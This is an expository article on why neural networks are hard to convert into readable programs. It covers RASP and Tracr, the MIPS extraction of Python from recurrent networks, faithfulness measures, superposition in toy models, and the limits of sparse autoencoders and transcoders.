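# Superposition and continuous computation as obstacles to converting neural networks into programs

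## What it means to turn a trained network into a program

Decompiling a neural network means rewriting the trained network as a program that gives the same outputs by the same internal steps. The term comes from ordinary software, where a decompiler turns machine code back into source code that a programmer can read. A trained network, like machine code, is hard to read. It consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs were right. Nobody can tell what a weight is for by looking at it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their work on small language models to turning compiled binaries back into source code.

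Someone who had such a program could step through it with a debugger and check every answer if the range of inputs were small enough. Researchers have turned some small networks into programs like this, most of them trained on a single task such as sorting a list or matching brackets. They have failed with other networks, usually because of how those networks store and combine information.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

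A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries forward whatever the network retains of the earlier items. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write it as

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Here $f$ takes the old state and the new item $x_i$ and returns the new state, and $g$ computes the answer $y_i$ from that state. Both functions stay the same at every step, so the network already has the form of a program loop. Suppose a network reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd. It has only two situations to tell apart. If its hidden state always lands near one of two points, an investigator can label the points "even" and "odd", write down the four possible transitions and discard the original numbers. The result is a finite-state machine, which has a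 fixed, finite set of states and a table of transitions between them.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, process all positions at once instead of looping over the input. The steps of the computation are the layers, which run in order. The input consists of tokens (words, pieces of words, or single symbols in the small tasks). Each token becomes a vector, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

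The layers are of two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head compares a "query" vector at that position with a "key" vector at each position it may draw on. It uses these comparisons to compute a weight for each source position, then adds a weighted average of the information from the source positions to the receiving position. MLP layers process each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiply by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible output.

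Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the outputs would stay the same. So the seventeenth number in the vector need not mean anything, and a variable, if there is one, lies along some direction that an investigator has to find. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions to carry their results. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one.

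### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Python is a poor match for this machinery, because a transformer cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language with the same restriction. Every value in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. The programmer starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new ones from them. Elementwise operations treat each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, on the input "hello", `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

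Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares two sequences and returns a grid of ones and zeros, with one row for each receiving position and one column for each source. For each row, `aggregate` averages the values in the selected columns. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives an example on the input "abc", where `select` compares the indices [0, 1, 2] with the sequence [1, 0, 2] using the rule "smaller than". Only index 0 is smaller than 1, so the first row is [1, 0, 0]. No index is smaller than 0, so the second row is [0, 0, 0]. Indices 0 and 1 are smaller than 2, so the third row is [1, 1, 0]. When `aggregate` applies this grid to the values [10, 20, 30], the result is [10, 0, 15].

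The first position receives 10 and the third receives the average of 10 and 20. The second selected nothing, so RASP fills in a default value, here 0. A real attention head must always attend to something, because its weights add up to one. The specially trained transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) handle this case with a dummy token at the start of the input that a head attends to whenever nothing matches.

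Useful programs in RASP can be very short. For example, a two-line program can count how often each letter occurs in a word of any length. For each position, it selects all positions that hold the same token, then counts the selected positions. Given "hello", it returns [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

Lindner and colleagues built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. The reverse is harder, and Friedman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no clear method for turning an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program.

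### Same outputs, same steps, short enough to read

People who talk about "the program inside a network" may want any of three things, and a conversion can provide one without the others.

The least demanding standard is a program with the same outputs as the network. Even this is hard to establish, because testing usually covers only a sample of inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined a program, extracted from a specially trained transformer, that does the counting task just described on sequences of numbers. It answered every sequence in its test sample correctly, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it returned six at every position. The code did count to seven, but the training data had contained no example with that answer, so seven was missing from the list of answers the program could give. Lee and colleagues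 then ran a sister model on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It got 42 wrong, about one in 8,000. A random sample of a thousand of these inputs would miss all 42 nearly nine times out of ten. These tests compare outputs with the correct answers, but a sample can also miss inputs on which a program and a network disagree.

One could close the gap by running the network on all 335,922 inputs and storing the answers in a lookup table. The table would match the network's output on every input, but it would be useless to a reader, who would have to work out from the rows that the task is counting. Allowing inputs one item longer would add another 1.7 million rows. The table also has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's.

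A stronger requirement is that the program also follow the same internal steps as the network, and a program that does is called *faithful*. For example, the RASP program for sorting counts how many tokens belong before each token and moves the token to that position, which takes two layers. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with only one layer on the task, and these still averaged 99.0 percent accuracy on test inputs. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the networks were probably using a different method. With a small alphabet, one head can count how often each symbol occurs, and each position can then compute from the counts which symbol it should hold. The RASP program would therefore match nearly all of these networks' outputs but probably would not be faithful to them.

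The look of an attention pattern is fairly weak evidence, though. A better test is to change something inside the network and watch the output. Suppose that, in a program, a certain head's step is to fetch the previous token and use nothing else. The investigator can replace the head's other inputs with constants and run the network again. If the predictions hold, the head did not need those inputs. The investigator can then replace the head's learned attention weights with the exact rule "one position back". If the predictions now change, the program is wrong about that step.

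Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, measure this with a score called *match accuracy*. It is the share of inputs on which the altered network makes the same prediction as the original at every position that counted in training, and they call a decompilation causally faithful if it scores at least 90 percent. Because the comparison is with the network's own predictions, a faithful program has to reproduce its mistakes too. Match accuracy compares only outputs, but it gives some evidence about the network's internals because the altered network is the original with parts removed or replaced. The 90 percent threshold is a choice that Huang and colleagues attribute to common sense. It allows different predictions on one input in ten, and they measure it on random samples. Pruning also finds a set of steps sufficient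 to produce the answers, which may be fewer than the network carries out.

An exact program can also be too long for a person to read. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer of the GPT-2 type can be rewritten exactly in a dialect of RASP, provided that one rescaling step (layer normalization) behaves linearly. The exact translation assigns a separate variable to every route that information can take through the layers, and the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer model had 56 lines and the program for a four-layer model had 16,201,616. Pruning by intervention reduced both to three lines.

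Readability in this sense also distinguishes a program from a *circuit*, the set of heads and layers responsible for some behaviour. Interpretability researchers more often look for circuits, but Huang and colleagues argue that a circuit usually holds only for one input length or one sentence template. A circuit for copying a string would connect the output to every position, since the relevant symbol might be anywhere, while a program covers all the positions with a single `aggregate`.

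### What a discrete program requires

Friedman and colleagues instead listed constraints under which a transformer can be converted into code automatically, and trained networks that satisfy them. These constraints suggest that an ordinary network would need separate variables and simple rules for combining them for a short discrete program to exist. The number of rules would also have to be small, which the constraints do not guarantee.

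The variables must be readable one at a time. In the networks of Friedman and colleagues, each named variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each component reads a small, fixed set of variables. In an ordinary transformer, several heads may write into the same subspace, which makes it difficult to trace where information came from. The things one hopes to read are *features*, properties of the input that the network represents internally, usually as directions in its activations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and each active feature adds an error, called interference, to the readings of features that overlap with it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, regard superposition as the main obstacle to extracting programs from transformers, because searching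 for a formula requires knowing its inputs and outputs. Training that compresses a network with clean, separate variables into fewer dimensions can also drop some variables and re-encode others, so that the program that described the original network no longer describes the compressed one.

The values must also either fall into a few discrete cases or obey a short formula. With a categorical or one-hot encoding, each possible value of a variable has its own dimension. A component that reads two such variables with ten values each can be printed as a table of a hundred rows. A numerical encoding stores the variable as a magnitude along a single direction, so there may be no finite table to print. Michaud and colleagues contrast a "fuzzy and continuous" network with a "precise and discrete" program. Their method first sorts the hidden states into discrete cases, which gives lookup tables, and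 then applies symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. This doesn't work when the values vary continuously without gaps, because rounding them into cases destroys information. Someone then has to find the right formula for the continuous quantities directly.

A network may have no short program even if its variables are discrete and fully interpretable, because it may combine them using too many rules. A *bag of heuristics* is a large set of partial rules that are insufficient individually but produce the answer when their outputs are combined. A faithful program for such a network has to list every rule. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models their method could not decompile work in a similar way, and they treat those failures as a finding about the networks. That is reasonable if the method would have found a short program where one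 existed, but they concede that it can miss one, for instance when layer normalization does not behave linearly or when an MLP layer does not split into simpler parts.

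## Recurrent networks translated into Python, and the tasks where translation failed

Researchers have been extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks since at least the 1990s. Many of their methods assume what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the "clustering hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, when a network is trained on a language that some finite-state machine can recognize, its hidden states form clusters that match the states of the smallest such machine.

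Michaud and colleagues built on this work in 2024 with MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS replaces the table of transitions with short formulas and outputs the result as Python, without anyone having to inspect the network. The networks were tiny even for 2024, but researchers have since reused the tasks and compared later extraction methods with MIPS.

### From weights to code

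MIPS starts by looking for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. A network's shape has five parameters: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of two small MLPs, $f$ and $g$. This gives about 75 million possible shapes, which Michaud and colleagues rank with shallow networks first. For each shape they try, they train five networks from different random starting weights. They move to larger shapes until one of the five networks answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly, then search back down for a smaller shape that also works.

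Of the 62 tasks, 16 needed a hidden state of only one number. The most demanding task, which reduces a row of grey pixels to black and white while preserving total brightness, needed 81. The size often matched how much the network had to remember. For example, repeating the item from $k$ steps earlier took $k+1$ numbers, enough to hold the current item and the $k$ before it.

Even the smallest network has weights that look random, partly because the coordinates of its hidden state are as arbitrary as those of a transformer's residual stream. Training lands on one of many equivalent versions by accident, and MIPS switches to a tidier one. When $f$ is linear, the hidden state follows

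$$h_i = W h_{i-1} + V x_i + b,$$

and the main step is to choose coordinates that make $W$ as nearly diagonal as possible, so that the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible. (Some matrices have no diagonal version, so MIPS uses the Jordan normal form, which also allows ones just above the diagonal.) Further steps simplify $V$ and remove redundant constants. MIPS then rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

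For example, when the task is to add up the last five numbers, the program extracted without the tidying contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With the tidying, the program has five variables that hold the last five inputs. The values shift along by one variable at each step, and the answer is `a+b+c+d+e`. Both programs are correct, but few people would recognize the task from the untidied one.

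The hidden states are still real numbers at this point. MIPS collects the states the network visits on many inputs and looks for one of two patterns. One is a set of $2^b$ clusters, which form if the states represent $b$ bits. For binary addition, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, so they represent two bits. The clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to them and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments and eight allow 40,320, but sixteen allow about 21 trillion. This may be why MIPS found a program for the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd) but not for the last four, which requires sixteen states.

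If the states represent integers, they lie on a regular lattice, and the *integer autoencoder* works out which integers each point stands for. Michaud and colleagues give an example with a single hidden number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Dividing the values by 1.5 leaves the same remainder each time, so they become

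$$1.5 \times \{1, 2, 4, 5\} + 0.2.$$

The network stores the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and then shifted by 0.2. The method works even though the integer 3 never occurred in the sample, because it relies on common divisors of the gaps between values. With several hidden numbers, each state has the form $h = Ak + b$, where $k$ is a list of integers, the columns of the matrix $A$ are the directions of the lattice, and $b$ is a fixed shift. MIPS finds $A$ the same way, using volumes instead of gaps. Real hidden states are noisy, so it treats remainders below a threshold as zero. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

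Once every state is a list of bits or integers, $f$ and $g$ become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a formula that fits each table. For bits, it collects several correct formulas and returns the shortest. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder, until one is correct on 100 data points.

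Apart from the names of the variables and some bookkeeping, this is the program that Michaud and colleagues obtained for binary addition:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        p = first[i]; q = second[i]
        digits.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = carry + p + q > 1
    return digits
```

The program reads two ten-bit numbers starting from the lowest digit. The carry bit becomes 1 when at least two of the three bits `carry`, `p` and `q` are 1. The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so the output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0, adds the carry, outputs 0 and carries 1 again. On the third step it outputs the carry. The result is 0, 0, 1 from the lowest digit up, which is 4. This is the method that children learn for decimal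 addition. Engineers call it a ripple-carry adder, and neither the network nor MIPS was given one to copy.

Michaud and colleagues then rewrote the program by hand in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers the program but not the network, whose accuracy they checked only on the test batches.

### Thirty-two of sixty-two tasks

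MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, meaning that its program gave the right answer every time. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from example lists, and it missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS's successes are very unevenly spread. The counts below are based on the journal version of the paper, which lists the part of MIPS responsible for each task.

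| Kind of formula | Solved | Examples of successes | Examples of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 of 18 | sums of the last few numbers, delays | motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean | 10 of 15 | binary addition, parity of all bits so far | parity of the last four bits, detecting alternating bits |
| Other integer formulas | 5 of 27 | absolute value, cumulative addition modulo 3 | addition in bases 3 to 7, addition modulo 4 to 8, running minimum and maximum, binary division, majority |
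| No solution expected | 0 of 2 | | palindromes, reducing grey pixels to black and white |

MIPS did very well when the network was linear, in which case it can extract the lattice directions straight from the weights. It failed on most tasks that needed a nonlinear formula over integers.

Some of these failures probably have more to do with the program search than with the networks. The networks for addition in bases 3, 4 and 5 had a test error of zero and were almost as small as the one for binary addition. But the obvious formula for the output digit in base 3, `(carry+p+q)%3`, has four operands and three operations, and the search allowed only six symbols. The search also had no operation for taking the larger of two numbers, and building one from the available operations seems to take more than six symbols, which would rule out the running maximum. Allowing longer formulas might recover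 these programs. The failures on addition modulo 4 to 8 probably arose before the search, when MIPS turned hidden states into integers, because `(a+b)%4` is as short as the formula it found for modulo 3. The network for addition modulo 8 had 67 hidden numbers, compared with one for modulo 3.

Correct programs are also not always readable. The program for the AND of two bits has two state variables and a six-clause formula, though `p and q` would have been enough.

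The test conditions were very favourable. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, choosing ones that a recurrent network should be able to solve, and dropped every task on which training fell short of 100 percent. The inputs were short lists of bits or integers, ten or twenty items long, and for each task they used the smallest network they could find. The score of 32 out of 62 therefore applies to networks selected for being small and accurate, and the rate would probably be lower for networks trained for other purposes. They present the work as a proof of concept, which seems right.

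The score also compares each program with the task instead of with the network. There is still some reason to think the programs are faithful to the networks, since their variables come from the hidden states and, like those states, change once per item. Within a single step, a program and its network may compute differently, because a formula like `carry ^ p ^ q` replaces whatever the neurons of $f$ do to reach the same result.

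### Noisy states and continuous states

Michaud and colleagues name two main reasons for failure. One is noise combined with nonlinearity. Their example is the task Diff_Abs_Values, which asks for the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. The hidden states were still close to a lattice, but MIPS assigned the wrong integers to a few of them. The correct formula needs only five symbols, so the search could have reached it. But the search accepts only formulas that are right on all the data points it checks, so a single wrong integer among them rules out the correct formula. According to Michaud and colleagues, a person can see the answer by looking at the same data. They report that many of their failures were near misses of some kind, and suggest training on a smaller range of numbers.

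The other, more fundamental reason is continuous computation. In the three Majority tasks, the network must find which number has occurred most often so far, choosing among 0 and 1, 0 to 2, or 0 to 3. With only 0 and 1, a simple program can add one for every 1, subtract one for every 0, and check the sign of the total. Michaud and colleagues say that MIPS failed because the networks represented information with continuous variables.

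The network sizes that Michaud and colleagues publish suggest how this could happen. For the task with 0 and 1, the search settled on a single hidden number and a linear $g$. Because $g$ is linear and the output has to be close to 0 or 1, the hidden number has to stay close to one of two values. But it must also record how far ahead the leading digit is, or the network couldn't detect when the lead changes. That record probably has to fit into small deviations around the two values. The test error is consistent with this, since it corresponds to outputs that miss the exact integer by around 0.09. A network that counted and then checked the sign would need a deeper $g$, and the ranking they describe penalizes depth in $g$ more than anything else. If this is right, the search for the smallest network made the program harder to extract.

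Even a network with continuous hidden values can visit only finitely many hidden states if its inputs have a bounded length and each item comes from a finite set, because there are only finitely many possible histories. A complete table of transitions therefore always exists. Michaud and colleagues use much the same argument to justify treating their networks as finite-state machines. However, the table may have a separate state for every history, which would make it no shorter than a list of all inputs with their answers.

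An invented example, which does not come from the paper, makes the difference concrete. Suppose that every input is $+1$ or $-1$, and compare two networks with one hidden number each:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + x_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_i = 0.9\,h_{i-1} + x_i.$$

The first is a counter. After 20 steps it can hold only 21 different values, the even numbers from $-20$ to $20$, because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The second is a leaky sum, in which older inputs gradually fade, so the order matters and each of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible 20-step histories gives a different value. (If two histories gave the same value, 0.9 would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all $-1$, 0 or 1. That is impossible, because the denominator of a fractional root in lowest terms must divide the leading coefficient, and 10 does not divide $\pm 1$.) All these values lie between about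 $-8.8$ and $8.8$, on average less than 0.00002 apart.

A clustering method finds no gaps in this set. If one cuts it into intervals anyway, two states in the same interval can land in different intervals after the same input, so the table would need two next states for one entry. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* describes this conflict as common in extraction by clustering. The integer autoencoder also fails. In exact arithmetic the values lie on a lattice, but its spacing is $2 \times 10^{-19}$, far below 0.001, the smallest threshold that MIPS tries. The leaky sum can still be written as a one-line program, `h = 0.9*h + x`. A person or a method that looked for a formula in real numbers could find it, but MIPS has to convert the states to integers first.

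Imperfect counters of roughly this kind occur in practice. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) points out that a network counting brackets must add exactly as much for an opening bracket as it subtracts for a closing one. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden number, and observed that networks trained in the standard way generally do not meet them. Small errors also matter more as inputs get longer. Zeng and Smyth had earlier observed that hidden states stop clustering reliably on longer sequences, according to *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023). They proposed changing the training instead of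 the extraction.

Michaud and colleagues expected that floating-point variables would probably fix the failures on the Majority tasks. Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer keeps real-valued variables. It matches MIPS on nearly all the tasks they share and also handles some continuous ones, but the published comparison doesn't include the Majority tasks. The task can be converted into a program, at least for transformers, since Huang and colleagues extracted a three-line program that finds the most frequent character from a histogram of the tokens.

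### Integers stored in overlapping directions

MIPS handled overlap between directions much better. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually stored $n$ integers linearly in $n$ dimensions, but along directions that were not at right angles. A linear function can undo this slant, which they suggest arises simply because there are many more slanted arrangements than perpendicular ones.

For example, suppose a network stores one integer along the direction $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The integers 2 and 5 then give the hidden state

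$$2 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).$$

This state extends 5 units along the first direction, although the first integer is 2. The other 3 units are interference from the second integer. The second coordinate depends only on the second integer, which must be $4 / 0.8 = 5$. Subtracting its contribution of 3 from the first coordinate leaves 2. In general, once MIPS has found the matrix $A$ in $h = Ak + b$, it can subtract $b$ and invert $A$ to recover all the integers.

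Overlap alone therefore did not stop the extraction. The inversion works because there are as many dimensions as integers and the directions are independent. If a network stored three freely varying integers in two dimensions, $A$ would have no inverse, and no linear function could recover all three.

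## More features than dimensions in toy networks

A nonlinear function can recover three values from two dimensions, as long as the values are rarely nonzero at the same time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to exploit this. They gave a network a list of $n$ numbers and trained it to pass them through a vector with only $m$ dimensions and restore them on the other side:

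$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each number in $x$ represents one feature. It is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the network reads each feature back along the same direction it used to store it. It then adds a constant and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative numbers to zero. Elhage and colleagues generated the data, so they knew what the features were, whereas nobody knows this for a language model.

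With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were usually nonzero. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it began to store additional features along overlapping directions. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, the features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions, with two features per dimension.

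An opposite pair shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference. A positive number means feature 1 is active, and a negative number means feature 2 is. If both are active, they cancel and the network reads both as absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates an expected squared error of $2p^2$ for this arrangement. A network that stores one feature exactly and always outputs zero for the other has an error of $p$. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is a tenth as large. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

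### Three features at 120 degrees

The triangle is the smallest case in which the directions overlap without being exact opposites. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac12$. If the network stores $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3$ and reads along $w_1$, it gets

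$$w_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3.$$

The last two terms are the interference. The following table shows what happens for several inputs, with $b = 0$.

| Features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

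With one active feature, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the result is exact. When two features are active at equal size, both come out at half strength. If one is less than half as large as the other, it disappears. Three equal features cancel to $h = 0$, so no method could tell this input from an empty one. No other arrangement of unit vectors has less total interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $n(n-m)/m$ on the sum of squared overlaps, which is 1.5 here, and the triangle meets it exactly.

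Someone decompiling this network would like to write `a = x1`. If each feature is active on one input in twenty, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.7 percent of inputs, so the line would be almost always right in a test on random inputs. But when feature 1 is active, another feature is also active about one time in ten, and the line is then wrong. If each feature were active half the time, the line would be wrong on three quarters of the inputs where feature 1 is active. The line therefore holds only while the features are sparse.

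The line `a = max(0, x1 - 0.5*x2 - 0.5*x3)` is always right, but it includes two features unrelated to the first. A network with thousands of overlapping features would need thousands of such terms in every line.

If at least one feature is zero, subtracting the smallest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 recovers the exact feature values from $h$. For example, (0.5, 0.5, −1) becomes (1, 1, 0). But the network still outputs these two active features at half strength, and a faithful program has to reproduce that.

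### Searching for the variables afterwards

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the feature directions in a finished network, or combine the two. In their toy networks, penalizing the size of the activations easily removed superposition but raised the error, and some later architectures prevent it by design. For existing networks, researchers have mostly tried to find the directions.

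The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained on activation vectors from the network under study. It turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad h = Dz + c + e.$$

Training makes the error $e$ small while keeping few latents active. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction. If a sparse autoencoder had found the three directions of the triangle and read them in one step, as the toy network does, it would rebuild only half of $h$ for the input (1, 1, 0), leaving the other half in $e$.

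A *transcoder* replaces the computation of an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input through sparse latents. This brings it closer to a program, because the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's value times a constant computable from the transcoders' weights. An investigator could write the later latent as `z7 = max(0, 0.8*z2 - 0.3*z5 + ...)`. The constants cover only the direct path through the residual stream, with the attention patterns held fixed.

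Transcoders have errors too, and the usual remedy is to add them back. An attribution graph traces how latents affect one another on a single prompt. It has an error node at every layer and token position, which holds the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. With these nodes, the graph reproduces the network's output on that prompt exactly. But the errors are recorded from the network, and there is no formula for them, so each new prompt requires running the original network again. A program that includes these error terms therefore still depends on the network it was supposed to replace. Leaving them out gives a program that runs on its own but may behave quite differently from the network.

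How much the errors contain depends on what one measures, and Shi and colleagues warn against converting one measure into another. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the share of activation variance that a sparse autoencoder with $N$ latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

The formula gives 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for a million. Its floor of 18.6 percent is an extrapolation, and a different method might go lower. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) measured influence instead of variance in an 18-layer model. Their replacement had ten million latents, each able to write to several layers, but 39 percent of the weighted influence from input to output still passed through an error node. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, the figure was 63 percent. Lindsey and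 colleagues (2025), who drew graphs of this influence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

These omissions can greatly affect behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about a hundred latents accounted for most of a small language model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits they interpreted in detail were even smaller and scored only 0.21 on their measure of faithfulness.

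The latents may also be poor variables. Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied one in Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It does not activate on "short", for which a different latent carries the first-letter information. The sparsity penalty explains this failure, called absorption. Because every "short" begins with S, using one latent for both facts incurs a smaller penalty than using two, and the reconstruction is just as good. A variable named `starts_with_s` would therefore be false for some words that start with S. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the list to reconstruct $h$ on their own, reduced the measured absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 on this spelling task.

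It is also hard to know whether an easily described latent is a variable the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze the candidate directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. On a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, the frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. A more demanding test, which edits a few latents and checks for a specific change in behaviour, distinguishes trained directions from random ones. This test is more useful for writing a program, since every line of a program amounts to a prediction about what happens when its inputs change.

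Even if we knew the correct directions, we would not know which connections belong in the code. In the triangle, the coefficient from feature 2 to output 1 is −0.5, though the task has no such connection. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to getting from explanations of single examples to an explanation of the whole model. According to Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues found a feature in a one-layer language model whose real connections and interference overlap in size, so no size cutoff can separate them. Olah and colleagues present this as a low-confidence report. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, which removes most of the interference, but a program has to work on all prompts.

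### Computing with shared neurons

The networks so far only stored values. Programs also perform operations, and a network can use the same neurons for several operations. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly that. This method would cover only 20 features with 40 neurons, but a network with 40 neurons and 100 sparse features learned to handle more features than it had neurons.

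"Toy Models of Superposition" traces one way a network can compute the absolute values of several inputs using shared neurons. Take a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$ and sends half of its value to output 1 and twice its value to output 2. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$, the neuron's value is 0.5. Output 2 receives the correct 1, and output 1 receives 0.25 when it should receive 0. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the neuron's value is 2. Output 1 receives the correct 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should receive 0. In this second case, another neuron pushes output 2 below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0. The arrangement works, but neither neuron corresponds to a line of a program that computes one absolute value.

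Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that much more extreme sharing is possible. Their inputs are $d$ yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active, and the task is to compute the AND of every pair. As Shi and colleagues describe it, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of inputs $i$ and $j$, one averages the outputs of all neurons that take both.

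Suppose each neuron takes a tenth of the inputs. If $i$ and $j$ are the only active inputs, every neuron in the average has the value 1, so the average is 1. If $i$ and some third input $k$ are active but $j$ is not, only the neurons that also take $k$ fire. These are about a tenth of the neurons in the average, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. A threshold of one half gives the right answer in both cases. With 1,000 inputs, each neuron would take about 100 of them and contribute to about 4,950 different ANDs.

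For a fixed number of active inputs, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of $d$, or roughly as $\sqrt d$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results apply to very large $d$. The bound for separate inputs contains the eighth power of the logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs, before constant factors. That is fewer than the 500 billion pairs of inputs, but still too many neurons for a practical layer.

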